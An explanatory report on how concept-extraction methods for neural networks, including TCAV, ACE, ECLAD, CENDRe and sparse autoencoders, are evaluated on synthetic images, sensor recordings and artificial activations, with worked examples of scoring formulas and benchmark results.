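# Testing concept-extraction methods for neural networks on realistic data

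## What is concept extraction, and why is it hard to check?

A neural network learns its own rules from examples for tasks such as sorting photographs, reading a sensor or continuing a text, and nobody writes those rules down. Concept extraction is a group of methods for recovering part of them. The methods search a trained network for concepts, which here means patterns that people can recognise and that a network may represent, such as a colour, an object part or a topic. They start without a list of what to look for. Much of the early work concerned image classifiers, and a good deal of the newer work concerns language models.

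### A classifier of metal castings

Suppose a factory photographs cast metal parts and trains a network to label each one "OK" or "defective". *ECLAD* (Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe, 2022) examines this case. The defective parts have pinholes, scratches or deformed edges, and an engineer wants the label to depend on those flaws. High accuracy does not show that it does, because if most of the defective parts happened to lie on a darker table, a network could score well by responding to the table.

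Feature attribution, an older family of tools, gives each pixel in a picture a weight for its influence on the output. The weights do not show which pixels together form a scratch, or whether the network distinguishes scratches from edges. Posada-Moreno and colleagues describe how this can mislead an inspector. If the network labels a part defective, and the part has dark edges and a shiny patch elsewhere, the inspector may blame the edges when the patch caused the label. The engineer needs to know which patterns the network distinguishes, how much each one affects the label, and where each one appears in the picture.

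ECLAD, the extraction method the paper is named after, returned ten concepts for a network trained on such castings. The most influential concept, which always scores 1.0, covered defects of every kind. Well-formed inner edges scored 0.49 and the background 0.00. The researchers judged this result by eye, against what a quality inspector would consider sensible, but a sensible-looking result can still be wrong about the network.

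### Three ways to find a concept

All of these methods work on activations, the numbers a network computes in its inner layers for a given input. One layer's activations for one picture form a long list, or equivalently a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In a convolutional network, the common design for images, the activations form a grid whose cells correspond roughly to regions of the picture. In a language model, each layer produces one list per token (a word or a piece of one).

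The simplest approach begins with a concept the user already has in mind. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, run photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs through the network and record the activations at one layer. They then fit a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in activation space, and the concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to that surface, pointing towards the striped side.

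Having a direction for "striped" does not yet show that stripes matter for "zebra". So take a zebra picture $x$ with activations $f(x)$, let $h$ be the function that turns those activations into the network's zebra score, and let $v$ be the CAV, scaled to length one. The sensitivity is

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v,$$

which is positive when a tiny step in the striped direction raises the zebra score. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the fraction of zebra pictures with $S(x) > 0$. Any random pile of photographs also yields some vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training against many random sets, typically 500, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

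The score has known weaknesses. It counts the signs of a concept's effects and ignores their sizes, so a concept with a tiny but consistent effect can get a perfect 1.0. It also measures whether a concept is related to a prediction, not whether it explains the prediction. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) illustrates the difference with a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of its on-off inputs are on. Someone who knows every input but one can do no better than guess the output. Similarly, a list of relevant concepts may lack the one that determines the prediction.

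TCAV is a supervised concept method, since it needs labelled examples of each concept. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, object that people can then test only the concepts they thought of. Their alternative, ACE, looks for groups in the activations:

1. Take pictures of one class (50 were enough in their experiments) and cut each into segments at three resolutions, to catch textures, object parts and whole objects.
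2. Resize every segment to the network's normal input size and compute its activations.
3. Cluster segments whose activations lie close together, and drop the outliers.
4. Treat each cluster as a concept and rank the clusters by TCAV score.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to Inception-V3, a widely used classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. For police vans, ACE ranked the tyre and the police logo among the top concepts. For basketball, it ranked the players' jerseys above the ball. They then inspected 50 of the training pictures and found a jersey in 48, so the result is plausible, and a hand-made list of concepts might well have missed it. ECLAD instead clusters the activations of single pixels, so no segmentation program fixes a concept's possible outlines in advance.

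The third approach learns a dictionary. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, start from the observation that a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. One proposed cause is superposition: the network represents more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and having only a few of them active at a time. If so, each activation vector $x$ is a sum of a few unknown directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover them. It computes coefficients $c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and rebuilds the vector as $\hat{x} = M^{T}c$, a weighted sum of the rows of $M$. Those rows are the dictionary. Training minimises

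$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the coefficients and so pushes most of them to zero. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

One dictionary entry found this way was active almost only on apostrophes. When Cunningham and colleagues removed it from the activations, the model's score for "s" as the next token was the main thing to fall, which fits because "s" follows the apostrophe in words like "let's". Most entries are harder to name. The researchers had a language model describe the first five entries of one dictionary and then predict, from the description alone, where each entry would be active. The correlations with the true activations ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are most useful for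 finding concepts the researcher does not yet know to look for, and less useful for detecting or acting on a concept chosen beforehand.

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) recasts the extraction methods of its time, including clustering, as forms of dictionary learning. Each method takes a matrix $A$ of activations from many inputs and approximates it as $A \approx ZD$, where the rows of $D$ are concept directions and $Z$ records how much of each concept every input has. K-means clustering, which ACE uses, assigns each input to a single concept. Principal component analysis lets every concept contribute to each input, and non-negative matrix factorisation falls in between. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) likewise finds that unsupervised methods differ only in their constraints on $Z$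 and $D$. Because the researcher chooses these constraints, two methods can return different concepts from the same network, and a good reconstruction of $A$ does not show which set the network uses.

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) train a network to first predict a fixed set of named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour, and then predict the label from those concepts alone. People choose and label the concepts before training, so the approach is supervised and does not extract concepts from an already trained network.

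### Two meanings of "concept localisation"

Researchers use the term "concept extraction" for two different tasks. Posada-Moreno and colleagues use it to mean finding the pixels that carry a concept. The result is a concept mask, a map of the part of the input assigned to that concept. In this report, "input localisation" means this task, whether it is applied to pixels, the time steps of a sensor recording or the words of a text.

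Another sort of concept localization method, activation localisation, looks for the direction, subspace or curved surface in a language model's activations that represents a concept such as animals or days of the week. (Days tend to lie on a circle, so a single direction would describe them badly.) *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compares ten of these methods under the name "concept localization methods". *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that study the inner workings of language models, has a "causal variable localization" track with much the same aim.

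A method that detects a concept in an image may not be able to locate it. TCAV flattens a whole layer into one vector, so a good "striped" direction can indicate that a photograph contains stripes without showing where they are. Schwalbe (2022) notes in the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* that it is hard to localise a concept in the input from image-level information alone. Some methods instead classify each cell of the activation grid separately, but a cell's position is an imperfect guide to the concept's location because a cell in a deep layer can draw on most of the image.

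The usual score for input localisation is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two masks share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a method marks 100 pixels as "scratch", an annotator marks 100 pixels, and 50 of them coincide. Together the masks cover 150 pixels, so the IoU is 50/150, or 0.33. This is a strict score, since half of each mask was right. IoU also gives no credit for near misses. A mask that forms a ring just outside the scratch shares no pixels with it and scores 0, the same as a mask in the opposite corner of the picture. Posada-Moreno and colleagues found such rings, which arise when activations shift off-centre as they pass through the layers, and chose a distance-based score instead. IoU does not apply to activation localisation, because a direction has no area.

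### What the data contain and what the network uses

Calculating an IoU requires a correct answer for comparison. People can supply one for the contents of a photograph, for example by outlining a bird's beak. But the photograph doesn't show whether the network uses the beak, and nobody can simply look that up in the network. Suppose an extraction method finds no "beak" concept in a bird classifier. The method gets the same score whether it missed a concept the network uses or correctly returned nothing because the network tells species apart by their plumage and ignores beaks.

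This happened when Posada-Moreno and colleagues ran ECLAD on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Specialists look for micro-aneurysms, hard exudates, blood vessels and large haemorrhages. ECLAD found concepts matching the first three but none specific to large haemorrhages. The researchers concluded that the network doesn't use some of the experts' cues. That may be true, but the haemorrhages might instead have been grouped into another cluster. The researchers had asked for ten concepts, and they warn elsewhere in the paper that too small a number can lump relevant features together.

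The opposite error is at least as easy to make, because a network can give the right answer about beaks without using the beak. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) studies models trained on CUB, a collection of 11,788 bird photographs. The usual training labels come from a majority vote within each species, so if most photographs of crows show black wings, every crow is labelled "black wings", including those whose wings are out of sight. These labels agree with the annotations of the individual photographs in only about 82% of cases. A network that recognises the species can therefore fill in "curved beak" from any cue to the species. When the researchers restricted each concept score to a small patch of the picture to see where it came from, scores for wing, tail and body concepts relied on the head. In a second type of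 model, covering up the relevant body part barely changed the concept's score. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes a similar finding from earlier masking experiments. All these models had the concept names and labels from the start, which ought to make them an easy case.

Examining activations alone does not show which information a network uses, because activations can hold information that later layers never use. Researchers often test for information by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from the activations. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) argues that a property must be extractable for the model to use it, but that being extractable does not guarantee use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites evidence that language models encode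 linguistic properties their training task did not require. It also draws a parallel with neuroscience, where researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how the person categorises it. A more direct test is to remove the information and see how the model's behaviour changes. Earlier work that did this, described in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), found that a probe's accuracy need not match the property's importance for the task.

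Faithfulness is the extent to which an explanation matches what the network actually uses. *FACE* (2025) measures it by deleting the supposedly important concepts from the activations one after another and recording how fast accuracy falls. Ghorbani and colleagues did something comparable with picture segments. After they removed the five top-ranked concepts, the network got more than 80% of its previously correct pictures wrong. In their experiments with people, participants picked the odd one out among six images 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled ones. This suggests that the clusters look coherent to people, but a cluster could look coherent without playing any part in the network's predictions.

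Scoring against human annotations can penalise a faithful method. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier work for assuming that concepts are small, belong to one class or match human expectations. If a network relies on a faint texture spread across the whole casting, no annotator will have outlined it, and a method that finds it gets no credit.

### Four kinds of test material

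Researchers cannot look up the full answer, so they test on cases where they know at least part of it. One option is synthetic data, which a program generates, so researchers know its contents and labels exactly. Posada-Moreno and colleagues generated images that each contained a "+" and either an "A" or a "B", and trained networks to name the letter. Because the "+" is in every image, it cannot help identify the letter, so a method that ranks it as important has probably made a mistake.

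Synthetic activations are made without a neural network. The researcher picks a set of feature directions, mixes them into artificial activation vectors and checks whether an SAE recovers the directions. The ground truth, meaning the independently known right answer, therefore includes the features themselves, which are unknown for a real language model.

Semi-synthetic data are real data that researchers alter or combine in controlled ways. Kim and colleagues put captions on photographs, so that a picture of a cab also carried the word "cab", and varied how much noise the image and the caption contained. Some networks trained on these pictures relied on the caption and others on the object. The researchers tested each network with only one of the two present, which gave them an approximate ground truth about what the network used as well as what the pictures contained.

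Annotated natural data are unaltered photographs, recordings or texts in which people have marked the concepts. CUB, for example, has attribute labels and marked points for 15 parts of the bird's body. Annotated natural data are the closest of the four kinds to what a deployed network has to handle, but CUB's annotations describe only the birds.

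## How does a test on synthetic inputs work?

When a program draws an image, it can also record which pixels belong to which object. Posada-Moreno and colleagues built a test for extraction methods on this basis and introduced it together with ECLAD in 2022. Earlier studies mostly judged extracted concepts by eye, asked volunteers to judge them, or checked whether a concept turned up in images whose labels mentioned it. That last check gives a number, but it doesn't show that the concept and the label refer to the same part of the picture. The ECLAD protocol compares positions, in six steps:

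1. Generate images and save a mask for every element in them.
2. Train networks to classify the images.
3. Run each extraction method on each network.
4. Make a mask for every extracted concept on every image.
5. Match each concept to the nearest element.
6. Score the concepts' positions and their importance.

### The images

Each image in the simplest dataset, AB, shows an A or a B with a "+" as a distractor, on a textured background. The A has a cork texture and the B is plain green. A network could tell the letters apart by shape or by surface, and both cues lie on the letter's pixels. The other five datasets each add a difficulty. All six have 200 images per class, each 224 by 224 pixels.

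| Dataset | What decides the class | Added difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AB | A or B | None (a basic check) |
| ABplus | A or B | Several more distractor symbols |
| Big-Small | A large or a small B | Only the size differs |
| CO | C or O, in the same texture | The difference is a missing stroke |
| colorGB | A blue or a green letter | Colour matters and shape does not |
| isA | A, or any letter from B to H | The network may need only part of the A |

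Posada-Moreno and colleagues train each network until its error stops falling, and assume that it then relies on the elements that define the classes.

### From concepts to masks

ECLAD takes the activation grids of four layers, stretches each one to the size of the image and stacks them, so that every pixel has a long list of numbers. It then groups these lists by k-means clustering. It works through the images in batches because holding the lists for a whole dataset in memory would be impractical, as *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0* (2023) explains. The centre of each cluster defines a concept, and the concept's mask consists of the pixels whose lists are closer to that centre than to any other.

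The researchers compared ECLAD with ACE and with a method usually called ConceptSHAP. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) introduced ConceptSHAP in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. It learns a small set of directions in activation space that hold enough information to recover the network's predictions. It then rates each direction by its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory, which here is the average gain in recovered accuracy when that direction joins a set of the others.

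ACE and ConceptSHAP don't directly output a mask as ECLAD does, so Posada-Moreno and colleagues derived one for each. For ACE, they cut each image into segments and tested every segment for the concept. For ConceptSHAP, they stretched its coarse concept map to the size of the image and kept the values above the mean. Both methods' scores therefore depend partly on choices that the methods' inventors did not make.

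The test also needs an importance score for each concept. ECLAD first calculates a sensitivity for every pixel, by multiplying the pixel's activations by the gradient of a class score with respect to them. Let $\bar{S}^{k}_{c}$ be the average sensitivity of class $k$'s score over all pixels of concept $c$. ECLAD takes this average once over images of class $k$ and once over all other images, and subtracts:

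$$\mathrm{CS}^{k}_{c} = \bar{S}^{k}_{c}(\text{images of class } k) - \bar{S}^{k}_{c}(\text{other images}).$$

Suppose the pixels of the "+" have an average sensitivity of 0.2 towards class A in images of an A, and also 0.2 in images of a B. The difference is zero, so the "+" counts as unimportant. ECLAD takes each concept's largest difference across the classes and divides it by the largest for any concept, so the top concept always scores 1.0. For ACE, the researchers rescaled the TCAV score to $2 \times \mathrm{TCAV} - 1$, so that the uninformative value of 0.5 becomes 0.

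### Matching concepts to elements

To match a concept $c$ to an element $p$ in image $x$, take every pixel of the element, measure the distance to the nearest pixel of the concept, and add up the results:

$$\mathrm{dst}_{p,c}(x) = \sum_{i \in p} \min_{j \in c} \lVert i - j \rVert .$$

Then do the same in the other direction, from concept to element. The association distance is the sum of the two, averaged over all images in the dataset $E$:

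$$\mathrm{DST}_{p,c} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{x \in E} \big( \mathrm{dst}_{p,c}(x) + \mathrm{dst}_{c,p}(x) \big).$$

For example, an element might cover pixels 3 to 5 in a strip of 12 pixels. If the concept covers pixels 4 to 6, the only element pixel outside the concept is pixel 3, which is one step away. The only concept pixel outside the element is pixel 6, also one step away, so the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. If the concept instead covers pixels 7 to 9, the element's pixels are 4, 3 and 2 steps from the concept, which adds up to 9. The concept's pixels are also 9 steps from the element in total, so the distance is 18.

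| Pixels the concept covers | Association distance | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 6 (a border around the element) | 6 | 0 |
| 7 to 9 | 18 | 0 |
| 10 to 12 | 36 | 0 |
| 1 to 12 (the whole strip) | 31 | 0.25 |

Unlike IoU, the distance separates the border from the distant misses. The mask that covers everything scores better than a miss at pixels 7 to 9 by IoU, but worse by distance.

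The CO dataset shows that a concept near a letter can matter even if it doesn't overlap the letter. One ResNet-18 trained on the dataset had a concept in the empty gap on the right of the C, where an O would have its closing stroke. That concept captures the difference between the classes but shares no pixels with the letter. Even when two masks do overlap, the amount of overlap can be misleading. When Posada-Moreno and colleagues slid one mask of an O across another, the overlap fell, then rose again at a shift of about 40 pixels, when one side of the first O reached the opposite side of the second.

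The test matches each concept to its closest element. A concept counts as aligned if that element helps determine the class and the distance between them is below a chosen threshold. All other concepts are unaligned, including those that match the "+" perfectly.

### The two scores

Representation correctness measures how closely the aligned concepts fit their elements. It is the average of their distances with a minus sign in front, so the best possible value is 0:

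$$\mathrm{RC} = -\frac{1}{|C_a|} \sum_{c \in C_a} \mathrm{DST}_{p_c,\,c},$$

where $C_a$ is the set of aligned concepts and $p_c$ is the element closest to $c$. Two aligned concepts at distances 2 and 6 give −4. The average includes only concepts that a method found and that passed the threshold. A method that finds the B and misses the A altogether therefore loses nothing on this score.

Importance correctness measures whether a method gives high importance to the aligned concepts and low importance to the rest. With $I_c$ for the importance of concept $c$ and $C_u$ for the unaligned set,

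$$\mathrm{IC} = \frac{1}{\max_{c} |I_c|} \left( \frac{1}{|C_a|} \sum_{c \in C_a} |I_c| - \frac{1}{|C_u|} \sum_{c \in C_u} |I_c| \right).$$

Suppose two aligned concepts have importances of 1.0 and 0.6, and two unaligned ones have 0.1 and 0.3. The averages are 0.8 and 0.2, and the largest importance is 1.0, so the importance correctness is (0.8 − 0.2) / 1.0 = 0.6. A value near 1 means the method assigned high importance to the deciding elements and almost none to everything else. A negative value means it assigned higher importance to the distractors.

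### How ECLAD, ACE and ConceptSHAP compared

Posada-Moreno and colleagues used the six synthetic datasets and two industrial datasets with marked defects from the MVTec-AD collection. They trained five network architectures on each dataset with 20 random seeds, which fix the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. This gave 800 networks, and they analysed each one with three methods. The methods did not run on equal terms, because ECLAD extracted 10 concepts from up to 200 images per class, while ACE formed 25 clusters for each class from 20 images, following its inventors' settings.

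The methods found different concepts in one ResNet-34 trained on AB. ECLAD returned separate concepts for the A, the B and the "+", and gave the "+" an importance near zero. ACE found the B and the "+" but not the A, and several of its concepts were random patches of background, some with high importance. ConceptSHAP found the B twice but not the A or the "+", because it searches for concepts that are sufficient to recover the model's predictions, and knowing whether a B is present is enough to determine the class.

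Across all runs, ECLAD and ACE did about equally well on position, and ConceptSHAP was consistently worse. ACE did better than ECLAD where the relevant feature had a sharp outline, as with the green B and the defects in the industrial leather images, which makes sense because ACE's segmentation program searches for such boundaries. ECLAD did better where the outline was less clear, as with the cork-textured A or the stroke that turns a C into an O.

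ECLAD's lead was in importance. The researchers say in one place that it had the best importance scores in all experiments, and in another that it had the best scores for most combinations of dataset and network. They plot the results without listing the numbers, so the size of the lead is hard to judge. ACE did worse partly because the TCAV score ignores the size of a concept's effect, so a patch of background can look decisive. But the test also suits ECLAD, because the distractors are equally common in both classes and ECLAD's importance score subtracts whatever affects a class equally in all images. A distractor that was more common in one class would be a harder test.

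Because the elements in a synthetic dataset are known, researchers can also see how a method's settings affect its results. On ABplus, with a DenseNet-121 network, ECLAD grouped the "X", the "+" and the "*" into one concept when it was set to extract five concepts. With ten, it separated them. With 20 or 50, it began to split the letters, so that one concept covered the centre of the B and another its surroundings, though the pieces of the important letters still received the highest importance scores. When ECLAD used a single late layer, it no longer found the "+" or the "*", and the concepts it did find had wide halos around them. On photographs without masks, a researcher would have trouble telling such artefacts from real properties of the network.

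### ConceptSHAP's earlier test

Three years before ECLAD, Yeh and colleagues tested their own method on synthetic images, without using masks. Each of 15 shapes appeared in an image with probability one half, in a random colour and position. The network had to predict 15 yes-or-no labels, all of which depended only on the first five shapes. For example, one label was true when shape 3 was present, and another was true when exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 was present. The correct answer was therefore the first five shapes, and the other ten were distractors.

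The researchers used each method to extract five concepts. For every concept, they collected the ten image patches closest to it in activation space, showed them to graduate students, and asked which of the 15 shapes the patches had in common. Each of the 20 participants judged two methods, so eight people judged each method. The researchers then counted how many of the five deciding shapes each participant had named.

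They also calculated an automatic score. If a concept $c$ stands for shape $v$, its strongest response anywhere in an image should reveal whether the shape is there. With $x_t$ for the activations of patch $t$, $e$ for a cut-off and $z_v$ for the true presence of the shape (1 or 0), the match is

$$\mathrm{Match}(c, v) = \Pr\big( \mathbf{1}[\max_t \, c \cdot x_t > e] = z_v \big).$$

The final score is the average of this accuracy over the five shapes, using the best concept for each. Since every shape is present half the time, guessing would score about 0.5.

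| Method | Deciding shapes named (of 5) | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| Principal component analysis | 3.9 | 0.88 |
| K-means | 3.8 | 0.86 |
| ACE, with square patches | 3.0 | 0.74 |
| ACE, with its usual segments | 2.8 | not calculated |

The weaker methods failed in several ways. ACE returned the same shape more than once, one principal component showed two shapes in all ten of its patches, and one k-means concept matched none of the deciding shapes.

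ConceptSHAP found every deciding shape here but missed the A in the AB example. Much of this difference comes from the labels. The 15 labels here are built from five shapes, so a search for concepts sufficient to recover all the predictions has to find all five. In the AB example, which has two classes with one letter each, the search can stop after finding the B. K-means and principal component analysis start at a disadvantage because they get no information about which shapes affect the labels. The automatic score also doesn't measure position. It measures whether a concept signals that a cross is somewhere in the image, which a concept could do well without marking the cross's outline.

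### Time series and softer scores

Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2026), in *CENDRe*, extended the protocol to networks that classify sensor recordings. Their main family of datasets, SyntheticLocal, uses a noisy wave of 400 time steps. A square (a flat raised block), a triangle or a rounded bump, each 40 steps long, appears at a random position in the wave. The two classes contain different shapes in some of the nine variants, while in others one class has a shape and the other has only the wave.

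CENDRe is an extraction method that modifies ECLAD in two ways. First, it sets the number of concepts automatically, by forming 50 small clusters of activations and merging them into the grouping with the clearest separation. Second, it uses gradients to calculate how strongly each time step contributes to a concept's presence, whereas ECLAD assigns each position to a single concept. The resulting masks are graded, with values between 0 and 1 after rescaling.

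Graded masks do not fit the original scores well, and the alignment threshold can turn a small change in a mask into a large change in a score. In the earlier example, the four concepts have importances 1.0, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. If the first concept's mask shifts just enough to cross the threshold, that concept moves to the unaligned group. The aligned average then falls to 0.6, the unaligned average rises to 0.47, and the importance correctness drops from 0.6 to 0.13.

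Holzapfel and colleagues therefore removed the threshold. They measure alignment by relevance mass accuracy, the fraction of a concept mask's total weight that falls inside the element. Let $A_{p,k}$ be this fraction for element $p$ and concept $k$, averaged over the dataset. For a recording with one channel and $n$ elements, the soft scores are

$$\mathrm{sRC} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{p} \max_k A_{p,k}, \qquad \mathrm{sIC} = \frac{\sum_k \left(\max_p A_{p,k}\right) I_k}{\sum_k I_k}.$$

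Soft representation correctness (sRC) finds the best concept for each element and averages over the elements, so a missed element now lowers the score. Soft importance correctness (sIC) is the average of the concepts' alignments, weighted by importance. If the four concepts have alignments of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, the sIC is 1.43/2.0, or about 0.72. If the first mask shifts slightly and its alignment drops to 0.85, the sIC falls by only 0.025.

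Despite these gains, the new measure has drawbacks. On the strip of 12 pixels, a mask on pixel 4 alone scores a full 1.0 because all of it lies inside the element, and the border around the element scores 0 again. The measure is also more lenient because Holzapfel and colleagues treat "no square here" as an element in its own right, with a mask over the rest of the recording. They do this because a network can recognise a class by the absence of a square. A concept that lies entirely in the background fully matches that element, whereas an important background concept counted against a method in the AB test.

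The researchers trained three architectures with 11 seeds each and compared three versions of CENDRe with ECLAD-ts (the time-series version of ECLAD) and MultiVISION, which clusters stretches of signal that strongly activate individual neurons. The averages over the nine SyntheticLocal datasets were as follows.

| Method | sRC | sIC |
|---|---|---|
| ECLAD-ts | 0.741 | 0.556 |
| CENDRe, k-means version | 0.704 | 0.658 |
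| CENDRe, standard version | 0.651 | 0.792 |
| CENDRe, density-based version | 0.633 | 0.858 |
| MultiVISION | 0.525 | 0.722 |

ECLAD-ts had the best sRC on all nine datasets, and the density-based version of CENDRe had the best sIC on all nine. The comparison favours ECLAD-ts on sRC, because the researchers ran it, MultiVISION and the k-means version of CENDRe with five different numbers of concepts and reported whichever gave the highest sRC. Nobody could choose that way on real data, where the right answer is unknown. The density-based version also benefits a little, because the averages exclude the 11 of 297 runs in which it returned no concepts.

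MultiVISION's result is a reason to be cautious about sIC. Holzapfel and colleagues saw no coherent pattern in its concepts, whose boundaries followed neither shape, but its sIC is much higher than ECLAD-ts's. The "absence" masks may explain this, because a large area of background matches them easily.

### The corners of the square

In one of the datasets, a network has to tell squares from triangles. ECLAD-ts marked the whole square uniformly. CENDRe marked the same region but put more weight on the corners, where the signal jumps and differs most visibly from the wave underneath. Holzapfel and colleagues suggest that the network relied mainly on the corners, and that CENDRe's sRC was lower because it was faithful to what the network used.

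The first half of this is plausible, since a sudden jump is enough to tell a square from a triangle. But it is inferred from the masks, and a more direct test would be to smooth the corners and see whether the prediction changes. The second half fits the score less well. Relevance mass accuracy does not penalise a mask for covering only part of an element, which is partly why the researchers chose it, so a mask confined to the corners would have scored 1.0. A method that concentrates on edges is prone to spilling weight over the edge of the square into the wave, which would lower the score.

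### Frequencies

Some patterns in a recording are easier to see as frequencies than as shapes. A second family of datasets, SyntheticFrequency, marks each class with peaks in a narrow frequency band, for example 70 to 75 Hz for one class and 170 to 175 Hz for the other. CENDRe can pass its gradients through a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, to produce a mask over frequencies instead of time steps. The time masks for these networks showed nothing recognisable, while the frequency masks picked out specific bands. The standard version scored 0.510 on sRC and 0.792 on sIC. The other two methods work only in time, so they could not be compared on this test.

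### How much depends on the random seed

Scores also varied a lot between runs of the same method. To measure this, Holzapfel and colleagues ran CENDRe on four datasets with 11 seeds and ten settings for the number of small clusters, from 11 to 3,200. They then calculated how much of the variance in the scores each factor explained. For the seed, they averaged each seed's scores over all cluster settings and divided the variance of those averages by the total variance. In the standard version, the seed explained 70% of the variance in sRC and 58% in sIC, while the number of small clusters explained 2% and 7%.

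The researchers use these figures to show that their one remaining setting hardly matters. The figures also mean that a single trained network is a poor basis for judging a method. The same seed controlled both training and extraction, so the analysis cannot show whether results varied because the networks learned different things or because extraction went differently on similar networks. It also compared the seed with only one setting, so it does not show whether the seed matters more than the choice of method.

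### Real bearings

Holzapfel and colleagues then turned to vibration recordings from healthy and damaged ball and roller bearings. These recordings had no masks, so the researchers could not calculate either score and judged the concepts qualitatively. On the first dataset, CWRU, the concepts mostly separated by type of fault, and one had a sharp peak near 2,000 Hz. On the second, BearingPD, two networks with different architectures and perfect validation accuracy yielded concepts in the same four frequency bands, between about 0.6 and 10 kHz. Because both networks gave the same bands, the result is less likely to be an accident of one network. All four bands lie in the region that engineers usually inspect for bearing damage, but that region is wide, so the overlap is weak evidence that the networks' decisions depend on these bands.

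## How are sparse autoencoders tested on artificial activations?

The synthetic images and sensor recordings described so far pass through a trained network. Researchers know what each input contains, but they have to assume which parts the network learned to use, and the case of the square's corners shows how uncertain that can be. Researchers can test sparse autoencoders (SAEs) without a network by using synthetic activations. An SAE receives only lists of numbers, so it trains the same way whether a language model or a short program produced them. Because the researcher chose the feature directions used to generate the activations, the test can measure exactly how well the SAE recovers those directions.

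### Three features in two dimensions

The main difficulty for an SAE is superposition. When there are more features than dimensions, the features' directions cannot all be at right angles, so some overlap. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) trace the idea to experiments that Elhage and colleagues ran on small autoencoders in 2022.

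A small example shows the problem. Suppose the activations have only two dimensions, and three features with the directions

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = (0, 1), \qquad d_3 = (0.6, 0.8).$$

The activation (0.6, 0.8) could equally come from feature 3 at strength 1 or from feature 1 at strength 0.6 together with feature 2 at strength 0.8. An SAE's sparsity penalty favours feature 3, because the coefficients then add up to 1.0 instead of 1.4. This choice is correct only if features rarely fire together. If features 1 and 2 always fired together in this ratio, no amount of data would distinguish the pair from a single feature.

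Overlap also makes features hard to detect. When feature 2 fires alone at strength 1, the activation has a projection of 0.8 onto the direction of feature 3. A detector that measures this projection needs a threshold above 0.8 to avoid a false alarm, so it misses feature 3 when that feature fires alone at strength 0.5.

The ambiguity disappears if only one feature can fire at a time, because every activation then lies on one of three rays. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites the general result from sparse coding, the older field that SAEs come from. If the directions are known, exact recovery is possible when no two sparse combinations of features give the same activation, which holds if few enough features are active and the directions are distinct enough. An SAE's task is harder because it must also learn the directions.

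### How SynthSAEBench makes an activation

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, scale this kind of test up to 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature gets a random direction, and an optimisation step then pushes the directions towards right angles as far as the space allows. The directions stay fixed from then on. To make one activation, the program goes through four steps:

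1. It decides which features fire. Every feature draws a random number from a bell curve and fires if the number exceeds the feature's threshold. The threshold is 0.25 for a feature that should fire in 40% of samples and 3.29 for one that should fire in 0.05%. The draws share 25 common random factors, so some features tend to fire together.
2. It draws a strength for each firing feature, around a mean that runs from 5.0 for the most common feature to 4.0 for the rarest.
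3. It applies a hierarchy. A child feature such as "dog" can be active only if its parent, "animal", is active. At most one child of the same parent can be active, so if "dog" and "bird" both fired, the program picks one at random and sets the other to zero. It then scales the child's strength by the parent's.
4. It multiplies each direction by its feature's strength, adds up the results and adds a small constant vector.

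Suppose "animal" has a mean strength of 5.0 and fires at 6.0 in one sample, while "dog" draws a strength of 4.5. The program multiplies 4.5 by 6.0/5.0, so "dog" enters the sum at 5.4. Without "animal", it would have entered at 0. In symbols, with $c_i$ for the final strength of feature $i$ and $b$ for the constant vector, the activation is

$$a = \sum_{i} c_i d_i + b .$$

The hierarchy makes child features rarer than intended, because it turns them off in every sample where the parent is inactive. The program compensates by raising their firing rates in step 1.

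### What the benchmark copies from real models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched some settings to real language models and had to guess others.

| Property | Standard setting | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the activation vectors | 28 on average, standard deviation 5 | Matched to one layer of Pythia-160m, a small language model |
| Overlap between a feature and its closest neighbour | Cosine of about 0.15 | Estimate for a billion features in Gemma-2-2b, a larger model |
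| Firing rates | From 40% down to 0.05% of samples | Power laws in natural data; the exact range is assumed |
| Number of features | 16,384 | Compromise between scale and speed |
| Hierarchy | 128 trees, with four children per parent and three levels below the root | Assumed |
| Correlation | 25 shared factors, weak | Assumed |

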